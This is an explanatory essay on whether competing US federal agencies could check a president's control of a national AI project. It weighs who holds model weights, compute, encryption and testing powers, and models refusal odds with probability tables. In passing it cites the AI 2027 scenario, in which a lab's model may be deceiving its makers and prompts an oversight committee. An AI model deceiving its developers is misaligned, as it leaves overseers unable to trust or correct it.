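# Rivalry between federal agencies as a check on presidential control of AI

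## What would it mean for federal agencies to check a president's control of AI?

The departments and agencies of the United States executive branch sit under one elected president, but each has its own mission, budget and staff, and they compete for money, jurisdiction and influence with the president. Lawyers and political scientists have long argued over whether this competition restrains presidents, an idea they call the internal separation of powers. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence because several agencies would share the work of any national AI project, a government-directed effort to build or control the most capable AI systems, whether in federal facilities or through private companies.

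Suppose the government runs its own copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models, in a Pentagon data centre. The president orders the staff there to use it to search American citizens' phone and location records and list the people who organise protests against the administration. Lawyers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and would supply some of the records, think the order is unlawful. So do the scientists at an Energy Department laboratory who adapted the model for government use. The Pentagon's lawyers think the order is lawful, and the attorney general agrees. Who could stop the order from being carried out?

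The case is invented, but the rules it involves are already in dispute. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security work. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that he used it to speed up adoption and revoke some of the previous administration's restrictions. The memorandum contains language about keeping AI use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties, which the privacy group EPIC dismissed as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

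People who see rivalry between agencies as a check on the president would expect the order to meet resistance. The NSA has a foreign mission to protect and allies on the congressional committees that fund it, and its leaders would take much of the blame for a domestic spying scandal. The laboratory's scientists have reputations outside government. Each organisation the order has to pass through has a chance to object, and control of the model ends up spread among them.

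The opposing view is that rivalry gives a president more agencies to choose from without reducing presidential control, because they all answer to the president. If one agency refuses a request, the president can ask another or replace the official who refused. In the hypothetical case, he already has the support of the Pentagon and the attorney general, and the NSA's objection may keep only some of the records from him.

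### Five powers

Either view could be right about one part of an AI project and wrong about another, because "control of AI" covers at least five powers: to build a model, to access it, to direct its use, to stop it, and to know what it is doing.

Building a frontier AI model takes researchers, money and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models). Whoever can gather these in one place decides who has such a model. In AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, a president does this using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the executive direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their compute to the leader, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. The president negotiates this with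 the heads of the companies, and no federal department has a veto.

Access means being able to run the model. Its strongest form is having a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can run. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that company heads or government officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems on grounds of security or productivity. In the invented case, if the NSA also had a copy, its analysts could find out for themselves what the search would produce instead of having to rely on the Pentagon's account.

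A person directs a model when it follows their instructions. Today, staff still type those instructions in, and they may refuse. Control also depends on how the developer has trained the model to rank the people who give it orders. In AI 2027, the written specification of the model's behaviour seems to rank the company's leaders highest, and a president might claim that position as commander-in-chief.

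In the summer of 2026, the executive branch showed that it could stop an AI model. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few rules, and that export controls had kept two of them, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended for several weeks. But the executive branch was stopping a company, and nothing in the episode gave an agency the means to stop a model that the president himself was using.

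An official cannot object to a use of AI that he has never heard of, so knowledge matters even though it looks like the weakest of the five. The NSA's lawyers in the invented case know about the search only because somebody asked them for records. If the Pentagon had held enough data of its own, they might have found out only from press reports. AI 2027 offers a simple remedy, which is to let every member of a governing committee read the logs of every exchange with the model, so that none of them can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

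### Checks, delays and compromises

A check is a power to stop, change or expose a president's action. Officials who resist an order do not always stop it. The NSA would have a check on the protest search if it could withhold records the search needed, or if one of its officials could lawfully report the search to Congress.

A delay only postpones the president's action unless circumstances change in the meantime. Three weeks of legal review would matter if a court ruled or the protests ended before the list arrived. Slowness also isn't good evidence that anybody is resisting, because tight control from the top can cause it too. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, published by the newsletter Statecraft, the interviewer cited a May 2025 case in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was reportedly approving every contract above $100,000 himself, leaving more than 200 contracts at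 the federal weather and oceans agency waiting for him.

It is harder to judge whether a compromise counts as a check. Suppose the White House agrees to search only the records of people with a foreign contact. If this takes most protest organisers off the list, the agencies have changed the action and the compromise amounts to a check. If nearly all of them stay on it, the president has what he wanted, as well as a legal memo. Agencies also get forced into compromises. Dean Ball, who wrote most of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, told Statecraft that when the president's senior aides all support something, even a cabinet secretary finds it hard to hold out and has to settle.

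### The agencies and the president's staff

The Pentagon commands the armed forces and would be the main military user of a government model. It also buys a great deal of technology, so its contracts shape what AI companies build for the government and on what terms.

The intelligence community is the set of federal organisations that collect and analyse intelligence, loosely coordinated by a Director of National Intelligence. The CIA is a separate agency, but several others, including the NSA, are part of the Pentagon, so counting the Pentagon and the intelligence community as two separate rivals counts the NSA twice. The defense secretary has authority over the NSA, while the intelligence director sets priorities for what it collects. The intelligence community is slow to act even for the White House, and Ball named it as one of the hardest parts of government in which to implement the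 Action Plan.

The Energy Department comes closer than any other department to having its own AI developers. It owns 17 national laboratories, which operate some of the world's largest scientific supercomputers, though contractors run nearly all of the labs. The department also oversees the design and maintenance of nuclear weapons.

The Commerce Department administers most technology export controls. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office that tests frontier models. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, including the secretary of state and the director of the FBI, but not the commerce secretary.

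The Justice Department includes the FBI and advises the rest of the executive branch on what the law allows. In a dispute like the one over the protest search, its legal opinion could well matter more than any agency's control of a data centre.

The National Security Council (NSC) does not belong on the same list, though descriptions of a national project often put it there. The president chairs the council, a forum where the heads of departments discuss security policy, and its staff works for him. The staff commands no troops, owns no laboratories and has no mission apart from his, so a quarrel between the NSC staff and the Pentagon sets the president's own people against a department. Early in AI 2027, OpenBrain shows its new model to the NSC, the Pentagon and the AI Safety Institute (CAISI's former name). The NSC is not an independent audience, because it is part of the president's office.

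White House staff get their way largely through a process called clearance. Every agency with a stake in a draft order comments on it, and the person who "holds the pen" decides between conflicting comments. Ball held the pen for most of the Action Plan. He split the document up and ran what he described as 20 to 40 separate consultations in parallel, showing each agency the passages that concerned it. The agencies got the full text only at the last minute, and even then had a say only on their own parts. Perhaps little was at stake, since the plan was a set of recommendations, but an adviser could handle a binding order about a government model in much the same way. The NSA's lawyers might then be consulted on a paragraph about records without being shown another about protesters.

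A president can be strong even with a small White House staff. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, reorganised the NSC. Much of its technology work passed to Ball's office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had about 25 or 30 people. Ball thought the change made his office stronger inside the White House and perhaps weaker against the departments. He also said that Trump would rather run the government through cabinet officers he knows well. In October 2026 Trump went further and gave the head of an agency a White House role as well. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that the sitting Director of National Intelligence took charge of a White House "Super Intelligence Force", which is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other outside groups. An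 objection from the intelligence agencies would now reach the White House through Clayton, who is also its AI czar.

### What a national project might look like

Most proposals for a national project begin with security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and that the stakes are too high to tolerate this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a congressional advisory commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It then examines the most extreme version, a single project under direct government control. The Defense Production Act might make this possible because it lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts.

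The best-known picture of a government AGI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted some form of this project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government more than outright nationalisation, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He worried mainly about private power, and wanted "a sane chain of command" in place of company heads who answer to nobody. He trusted courts, laws, norms and generals who refuse illegal orders as restraints. In a footnote, he added Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, because the Manhattan Project had been kept secret from Congress and even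 the vice president. His argument does not include rivalry between agencies, and a merged project with one chain of command would leave little room for it. He conceded that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would function.

AI 2027 describes the mechanism in more detail. After a leak reveals that OpenBrain's model may be deceiving its makers, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees, which votes 6–4 to slow down. The committee later grows to five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, and the whole committee must approve any change to the model's specification. That would be a check on the president, who could not make the change alone. But only the executives are independent of him. The other officials work for him, and the scenario gives no reason to think they would vote against him.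 On the largest question, whether to race China or make a deal, the president consults the committee and then decides. The AI Futures Project did not recommend any of this. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group's 2026 proposal is to delay superintelligence to 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries, which again puts the checks outside the executive branch.

The loosest arrangement, and the one in place in 2026, is a partnership in which companies own the models and agencies buy, test and sometimes restrict them. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models' cyberattack and defence capabilities (Fudan University, 2026). Three days later, NSPM-11 ordered deeper partnerships with AI companies and protection of their models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security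 agencies to move faster on AI*). Klare (2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*) saw the two directives as a turn to a more "custodial" stance after a year of leaving companies fairly free.

Under an accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29, each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor and a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these four layers reserves a place for a federal agency, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A week earlier, he had floated an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force. He gave few details of its mission, authority or place in government (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would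 that actually look like?*), so it is too early to say whether it would be another rival to the existing agencies or a way for the president to bypass them.

This more closely resembles an early chapter of AI 2027 than Aschenbrenner's Project. In that chapter, officials see the new model and somebody suggests nationalisation, but the president's advisers advise him against it, and he settles for stricter security terms in the company's Pentagon contract. There is no joint committee yet, either in that chapter or in Washington. Very little matches Aschenbrenner's Project, since the laboratories have not merged and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors on the day of the accord.

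Under such a partnership, a company outside the government could resist the order to search for protest organisers. If it runs the model on its own machines, it could refuse the work or cut off the service. It would have much less to withhold if it had already delivered the model's weights to a Pentagon data centre.

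## Which agencies hold what a national AI project would need?

Private companies hold the weights of the frontier models and most of the compute, the two inputs to a national AI project that are hardest to replace. Federal agencies hold secure networks, secret data, some of the scientists and testers, and legal powers that can stop a company. An agency can make a president bargain only if the project needs something that the agency has and the president cannot get elsewhere. Its bargaining power also depends on the source of its authority, because a president can take back a task he assigned by memorandum more easily than he can move a power that Congress gave a department by statute.

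### Compute and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs the programme that sounds most like a national project. In November 2025 Trump created the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up research with AI, and put the energy secretary in charge of carrying it out. FedScoop reported that his order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The working goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

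In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, and the Department of Energy named the first 278 projects it would fund (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). By October there were 297 (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). A consortium of more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities, supports the work. Some of the work is military, since faster weapons design is among the mission's stated challenges. But funding a few hundred separate science projects doesn't amount to building one frontier model.

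The department's three best-known supercomputers are El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, with theoretical peaks of 2,746, 2,055 and 1,980 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). Two planned AI systems at Argonne, Solstice and Equinox, are to have 100,000 and 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The quoted figure for the pair, 2,200 exaflops, isn't comparable with El Capitan's peak, although it is about 800 times larger. As HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* explains, supercomputer rankings count high-precision arithmetic, while Nvidia's number is for AI calculations, which can be much less precise.

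It is also unclear how much of this exists. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promised Equinox for 2026, but AIP, the physics organisation, noted that it gave no operating date for Solstice. In mid-2026 Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "being planned". Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, could not find out who was paying for Solstice or where it would be located.

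Even these government machines depend on companies. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in the Argonne systems. At Oak Ridge, AMD leads the Lux AI cluster, which uses Oracle's cloud infrastructure (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025). Microsoft has offered Genesis researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years. A January 2025 executive order, published on GovInfo, states that building AI in the United States takes "enormous private-sector investments".

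Trump gave the job of planning more government compute to his own staff. In NSPM-11, he told his science adviser and budget director to write a roadmap within 90 days for giving every national security agency enough computing power. The roadmap is to cover high-security AI facilities and a test range. The defense and energy secretaries, the intelligence director and the NSA director coordinate on the roadmap but do not write it.

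### Model weights and bargaining power

NSPM-11 also made buying from companies the normal way for national security agencies to get AI. They are to adapt commercial or open-source products, and may build their own where security or the mission rules those out. The defense secretary, the intelligence director and the heads of other departments with intelligence units had 120 days to revise their procurement so they could quickly get the newest models from several vendors.

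The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office was called the Chief Digital and AI Office until Trump ordered agencies in September to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence". The office runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and for combining intelligence. The software company Palantir built it. Pentagon staff can also use commercial chatbots through GenAI.mil, a department site that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon controls who logs in to both systems and what they use them for, but companies supply the technology.

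The Pentagon has also become less open about who is in charge. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's website now names only two officials and that spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. An official in another department who objected to some use of Maven might have trouble learning whom to contact.

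Agencies without their own model weights have to ask developers for access. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos even though the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, had blacklisted the company. That same week Anthropic's chief executive met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary, and people familiar with the meeting expected the next talks to be about how departments other than the Pentagon would use the model.

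Company ownership therefore weakens an agency in two ways. An agency that breaks with a company can't stop it from selling to other agencies, and the president or his staff can go directly to the company if the agency refuses him. No single company is indispensable either, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to keep several suppliers. The government would struggle to do without the companies only if they all refused at once.

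Keeping copies of models inside the government would change this, but would not necessarily help agencies resist. NSPM-11 gave the intelligence director, the defense and energy secretaries and the NSA director 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models, and agencies are to share the technology they customise or develop wherever possible. More officials could then run a model and see what it produces, but more agencies could also do a job that one of them had refused. The same is true of open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to run. The White House told developers in August that its testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

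### Testing, and Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 CAISI looked like the government's main tester of frontier models. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, whose *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with weakened or removed safeguards so it could see what the models were capable of. It needed the companies' consent for all of this testing, which it could do in classified settings and with experts from other agencies.

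Four weeks later Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which covers AI and cybersecurity. It does not mention CAISI and includes Commerce only as a department to consult, through the director of NIST.

| Task in the order | Who leads | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | No one specified |
| Cyber defence of Pentagon systems | Defense secretary | No one specified |
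| Cyber defence of civilian agencies' systems | Homeland Security, through its cyber agency CISA | Budget director, national security adviser, national cyber director |
| Clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA |
| Classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and a scheme for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA together | National cyber director, science adviser, NIST |
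| Deciding which models are "covered frontier models" | NSA director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA, other Pentagon officials |

The order makes three agencies joint leaders of the benchmark and the access scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the NSA as the lead on the benchmark and the Treasury as the lead on the access scheme, which is probably a fair guess at how the agencies would divide the work.

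Under the access scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold for a covered frontier model, which depends on how good the model is at cyberattack and defence. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that the developer and the government choose together to receive it early. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit, so the NSA cannot block a model's release by labelling it a covered frontier model.

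The label still gives the NSA a strong position, because the agency helps set the threshold and then decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that no outsider would catch the NSA's errors. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies kept the final decision.

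Much of the NSA's work here is secret. In August the administration settled the framework with the companies that attended a White House meeting, but it did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) could not learn the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that in mid-August the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, had written to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. If those reports were right, the public lost access to new CAISI results as a secret process was taking over.

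Agencies other than the NSA could do the testing. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, has built its own cluster of AI chips to try out models, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026). Congress has told the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards for public models running in classified environments (ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* summarises the provision). Only the NSA has the authority to apply the label, but Trump could give that authority to someone else by amending his order.

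### Classified networks, data and staff

A secret AI project would need computers cleared to handle classified work, which the government calls national security systems. Trump reorganised control of these systems in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a week after NSPM-11. The Committee on National Security Systems can issue directives that bind every agency with such a system. A member of the NSC staff chairs it, and its four members represent the Pentagon, the intelligence director, the budget office and the NSA. The CIA, Commerce and the Justice Department may only recommend advisers. The Energy Department is on neither list, although it has secret weapons work to protect, so it would need an invitation to take part.

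Under NSPM-12, the NSA director is also the "National Manager" for these systems. If a serious security threat appears, the director can issue an emergency directive telling another agency to take "any lawful action" on a system, even one that a contractor operates. Of the powers the June documents give agencies, this comes closest to letting one shut down another's system. But it exists to protect systems from intruders, and the memorandum's final section bars implementation measures that impede military or intelligence activities. In the invented case of the protest search, the NSA could respond if hackers got into the Pentagon's data centre. If its lawyers only thought the search was unlawful, it would have no obvious basis for using this power.

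NSPM-12 shifted some of the NSA's other powers to the committee. The NSA had issued standing directives under an earlier presidential memorandum. The committee is to decide which of these to keep and add them to its own rules, and the NSA will then withdraw the originals as appropriate. This moves authority over the retained rules from an agency to a committee chaired by the president's staff.

The NSA kept control of encryption. It designs, builds, tests and delivers the cryptographic keys for national security systems and approves the products that protect them. It also tests the equipment that moves information between networks at different levels of secrecy. A new government data centre for a frontier model would need both encryption and this transfer equipment. The CIA also has bargaining power because it provides commercial cloud services to other agencies. NSPM-12 leaves the CIA and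 the committee to negotiate how those services are treated.

Data is harder to classify as replaceable. The NSA holds foreign communications that nobody else intercepted, and the Energy Department's laboratories hold nuclear weapons designs. Either could be essential for one use of a model and irrelevant to another. The data exchanges that NSPM-11 ordered would also weaken an agency's control over its data, since an agency cannot withhold records that another has already copied.

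NSPM-11 tells agencies to use special pay and hiring rules for AI specialists, and tells the federal personnel office to start an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) points out that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve would work, and says defence contractors may feel obliged to take part. Many people with the right experience work for the companies that own the AI models' weights.

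NSPM-11 assigns the defense and energy secretaries, the intelligence director and the NSA director to help companies protect their models. The help may include sharing intelligence on threats and vetting employees. If one agency held back, the other three would still have the same assignment.

### Money and legal powers over companies

Congress supplies the money, and all three of the June documents depend on existing or future appropriations. This left some agencies with duties but no obvious budget. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse it was supposed to lead. Energy is better off because it has Genesis, but reports have said that the office of Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, was diverting research funds to it. Gil disputes those reports. The White House budget office is involved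 in nearly all of this. Its director helps to write the compute roadmap, sits on the committee for national security systems and looks for grant money under the June 2 order.

Commerce has the export controls that led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its June letter told Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The shutdown came less than two weeks after Trump put the department in a consulting role on June 2. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Writers at the law site Just Security thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs an export licence for certain activities.

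The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies hold their own contracts, and NSPM-11 directs them to end those with companies that repeatedly depart from the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions lasting up to a year but must report each one to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. By contrast, Congress gave the main powers of the Defense Production Act to the president, who delegates them. An agency that uses the act is using his authority and could hardly withhold it from him.

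### Inputs that only one agency can supply

The table sets out the position in late 2026. Its last column asks whether a president who met a refusal could go elsewhere.

| Input | Main holders | Source of authority | Could another agency or company supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model weights | AI companies | Ownership | Yes, another company; no agency has an equivalent of its own |
| Compute | AI and cloud companies; Energy Department laboratories | Ownership; congressional funding | Yes, mainly companies |
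| Technical staff | AI companies; laboratory contractors | Employment and government contracts | Mostly, with delay; weapons scientists are the exception |
| Classified networks | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, Energy | Federal information security law; NSPM-12 | Yes for the computers; not readily for NSA encryption |
| Secret data | The agency that collected or produced it | Statutes and presidential directives | Only if another agency has a copy |
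| Model testing | CAISI, NSA | Company agreements; Executive Order 14409 | Yes, including other intelligence agencies and research centres |
| "Covered frontier model" label | NSA director | Executive Order 14409 | Yes, if the president changes the order |
| Money | Congress, through departments' budgets | Appropriations | Other departments, within limits set by Congress |
| Export controls on AI | Commerce | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | Not under the same licensing system |
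| Contract pressure | Pentagon, intelligence agencies | Procurement law; NSPM-11 | Yes, any large government buyer |

A president doesn't need any particular agency to build or run a frontier model. The president could get the weights from one company and the compute from another, and choose among several agencies to manage the work. But one agency looks necessary in three narrower areas.

The NSA is the clearest example of an agency that holds something the project would need, because it makes encryption keys. Trump could quickly transfer its formal role to another agency, but reproducing the staff and facilities that make the keys would take far longer. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, however, so this gives it more of an advantage over the CIA or the Energy Department than over the defense secretary.

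A national AI project would need the Energy Department for any work involving nuclear weapons. Only its laboratories have both the design data and the people to judge whether, for example, a model's answers would help someone build a bomb. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* described a leading role for the department in assessing AI risks under a 2024 presidential memorandum. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum, but the laboratories still have the weapons scientists and their data.

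A president who wants to use export controls against an AI company needs the Commerce Department's cooperation. Commerce's refusal would protect the company only from those controls, and would not stop the president from using a model the government already had.

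## When can an agency's refusal stop a president?

An agency's refusal stops a presidential order only if the order cannot go ahead without that agency. The NSA, for example, is required for anything that needs new encryption keys. The agencies that could run a frontier model for the president are interchangeable, so only one of them has to agree.

### All of them or any one of them

Suppose four agencies decide independently whether to carry out an order, and each complies with probability 0.8. If the order needs all four, it goes ahead about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If it needs only one of them, and they are just as willing to comply, it fails only when all four refuse. That happens 0.16 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the order goes ahead about 99.8 percent of the time.

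If *n* agencies each comply independently with probability *p*, the order goes ahead with probability *p*ⁿ when it needs every agency and 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ when it needs only one. If each agency has an 80 percent chance of complying, adding a fifth agency to four lowers the order's chance of going ahead from 41 to 33 percent when all must comply. When any one of them is enough, the fifth agency reduces the chance of failure from 0.16 to 0.03 percent.

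The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also worked out the cases in between, where an organisation accepts a project if at least some minimum number of its members approve. With four agencies, their formula gives these chances that an order goes ahead:

| How many of the four must agree | Each complies with probability 0.5 | Each complies with probability 0.8 |
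|---|---|---|
| All four | 6% | 41% |
| Any three | 31% | 82% |
| Any two | 69% | 97% |
| Any one | 94% | 99.8% |

Being able to do without just one agency makes a large difference. In the right-hand column, it doubles the president's chances.

Many real orders need the cooperation of one particular agency and any one of several others. In the invented case of the protest search, suppose three organisations could run the model, each complying with probability 0.8, but only the NSA has the records, and it complies with probability 0.5. The search goes ahead about 50 percent of the time, and a fourth organisation able to run the model would barely change that. If a second agency got a copy of the records and complied with probability 0.8, the figure would rise to 89 percent. The data exchanges that NSPM-11 ordered therefore matter more to the president's control than another data centre would.

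Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of multiplication famous among political scientists in *Implementation* (1973). They treated a federal programme as a series of approvals, each with its own probability, and the product was so small that any programme's success seemed paradoxical. Alexander (1989) tested the model in *Improbable Implementation* and concluded that its result depended on its assumptions and that its probabilities had no empirical basis. The 0.5 and 0.8 used here also have no empirical basis. They illustrate how the two arrangements differ and are not estimates of any real president's chances.

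### Replacing officials who refuse

If four agencies must all agree to carry out an order, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of agreeing, the order goes through about 6 percent of the time. This check is weaker where the law lets a president dismiss an official who refuses and appoint someone else.

Suppose the president can try up to three successive heads at each agency, and each head complies with probability 0.5. An agency then holds out only if all three refuse, which happens one time in eight. Each agency therefore complies with probability 0.875, and all four comply about 59 percent of the time (0.875⁴).

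Even this figure may be too low, because the calculation assumes that each new head is as likely to refuse as the last, and a president would look for someone more willing. If replacements comply with probability 0.8, the figure rises to about 92 percent. But a president who used all these attempts at every agency would appoint three new heads on average in the original example, which is hard to do quietly. Some presidents would give up after the first dismissal made the news.

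Bowen (1982) made a similar correction to Pressman and Wildavsky's argument. Their multiplication left out that people who meet an obstacle can try again, bundle several approvals together, use early approvals to win later ones, or settle for a smaller policy. Once Bowen allowed for these tactics, success looked much more likely. A president can use all of them. For example, calling four agency heads to one Oval Office meeting could turn four separate decisions into something closer to one.

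### Shared loyalty and shared fear

The multiplication is valid only if the agencies decide independently of one another, which is doubtful when the same president has chosen all their leaders.

Suppose half of all cabinets are loyal, with members who each comply with probability 0.9, and half are cautious, with members who each comply with probability 0.1. The average agency still complies half the time, but agencies in the same cabinet now tend to act alike. An order that needs all four agencies gets through 33 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if the agencies decided independently, because a loyal cabinet usually agrees as a group. An order that needs any one of the four gets through 67 percent of the time instead of 94, because a cautious cabinet usually refuses as a group. A president with a loyal cabinet succeeds 66 percent of the time when all four agencies are required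 and almost always when any one is enough.

Dismissing one agency head for refusing can also make the other three afraid to refuse. A legal opinion can have the same effect on all the agencies without any threat. If the Justice Department declares the protest search lawful, the lawyers at every agency lose their best argument against it at once.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis uses that term for actors who must agree before a policy can change. He argues that an extra veto player makes change harder only if it wants something different enough from what the others want. By that reasoning, the number of agencies that must sign an order is a poor measure of how hard it is to get signed. If the defense and energy secretaries both want what the White House wants, requiring their signatures adds no check on the president.

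Adding reviewers can also make each of them less careful. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes this free-riding among the veto players who review legislation. Each pays close attention only some of the time, since someone else may catch the problem, and sometimes a bad bill gets past all of them. The result can be worse than with a single decision-maker. For example, if four careless agencies each independently approve a bad order 85 percent of the time, all four will approve it 52 percent of the time. One careful agency that approves it half the time is a slightly better check.

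### Duplication as insurance against failure

The early theory of duplicated agencies was about keeping government working when one part failed, not about restraining presidents. Martin Landau's 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, begins with a pilot who landed an airliner with a faulty rudder because other features of the aircraft made up for the fault. Landau thought reformers who wanted to strip duplication out of government were taking the kind of risk that aircraft designers avoid. He compared an organisation without spare parts to a string of lights: "When one bulb blows, everything goes." Jonathan Bendor developed the idea at book length in *Parallel Systems: Redundancy in Government* (1985).

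Landau wanted government to have backups so that it would keep working when a part of it failed. But those backups also help a president get around an agency that refuses an order, because a second agency able to do the same job can carry it out instead. A refusal is therefore less likely to stop a president when the government has many such backups.

Engineers call parts serial when all of them must work and parallel when one is enough. Each arrangement is prone to a different mistake. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both mistakes and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. If every official in a chain must approve a launch, NASA is less likely to launch an unsafe shuttle but more likely to keep a safe one on the ground.

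The same trade-off applies to presidential orders. Suppose each agency independently approves 95 percent of lawful orders and 50 percent of unlawful ones. If all four agencies must approve an order, only 6 percent of unlawful orders get through, but nearly a fifth of lawful ones are blocked. If approval from any one of the four is enough, almost every lawful order gets through, but so do 94 percent of unlawful ones. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, requiring more approvals makes sense when bad projects are common or do a lot of damage. That supports requiring several agencies to agree before a government AI model searches citizens' records, but it gives little support for requiring the same agreement before anyone can repair a hacked federal network.

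The people in Sah and Stiglitz's model all want the same thing and differ only in judgement, unlike rival agencies. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) gives agencies their own aims. A political superior decides how many agencies should work on a task, and the agencies choose what policy to pursue or how hard to work. Duplication can help a superior whose agencies all disagree with her. It helps less if even one agency shares similar preferences with her, presumably because she can rely on that one. Several agencies can also achieve less than one would alone if each leaves the effort to the others.

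If the superior in Ting's model is the president, the model shows how duplication helps the president control agencies. But a president who gives the same AI project to four reluctant agencies may get four half-hearted efforts.

### Katyal's overlapping agencies

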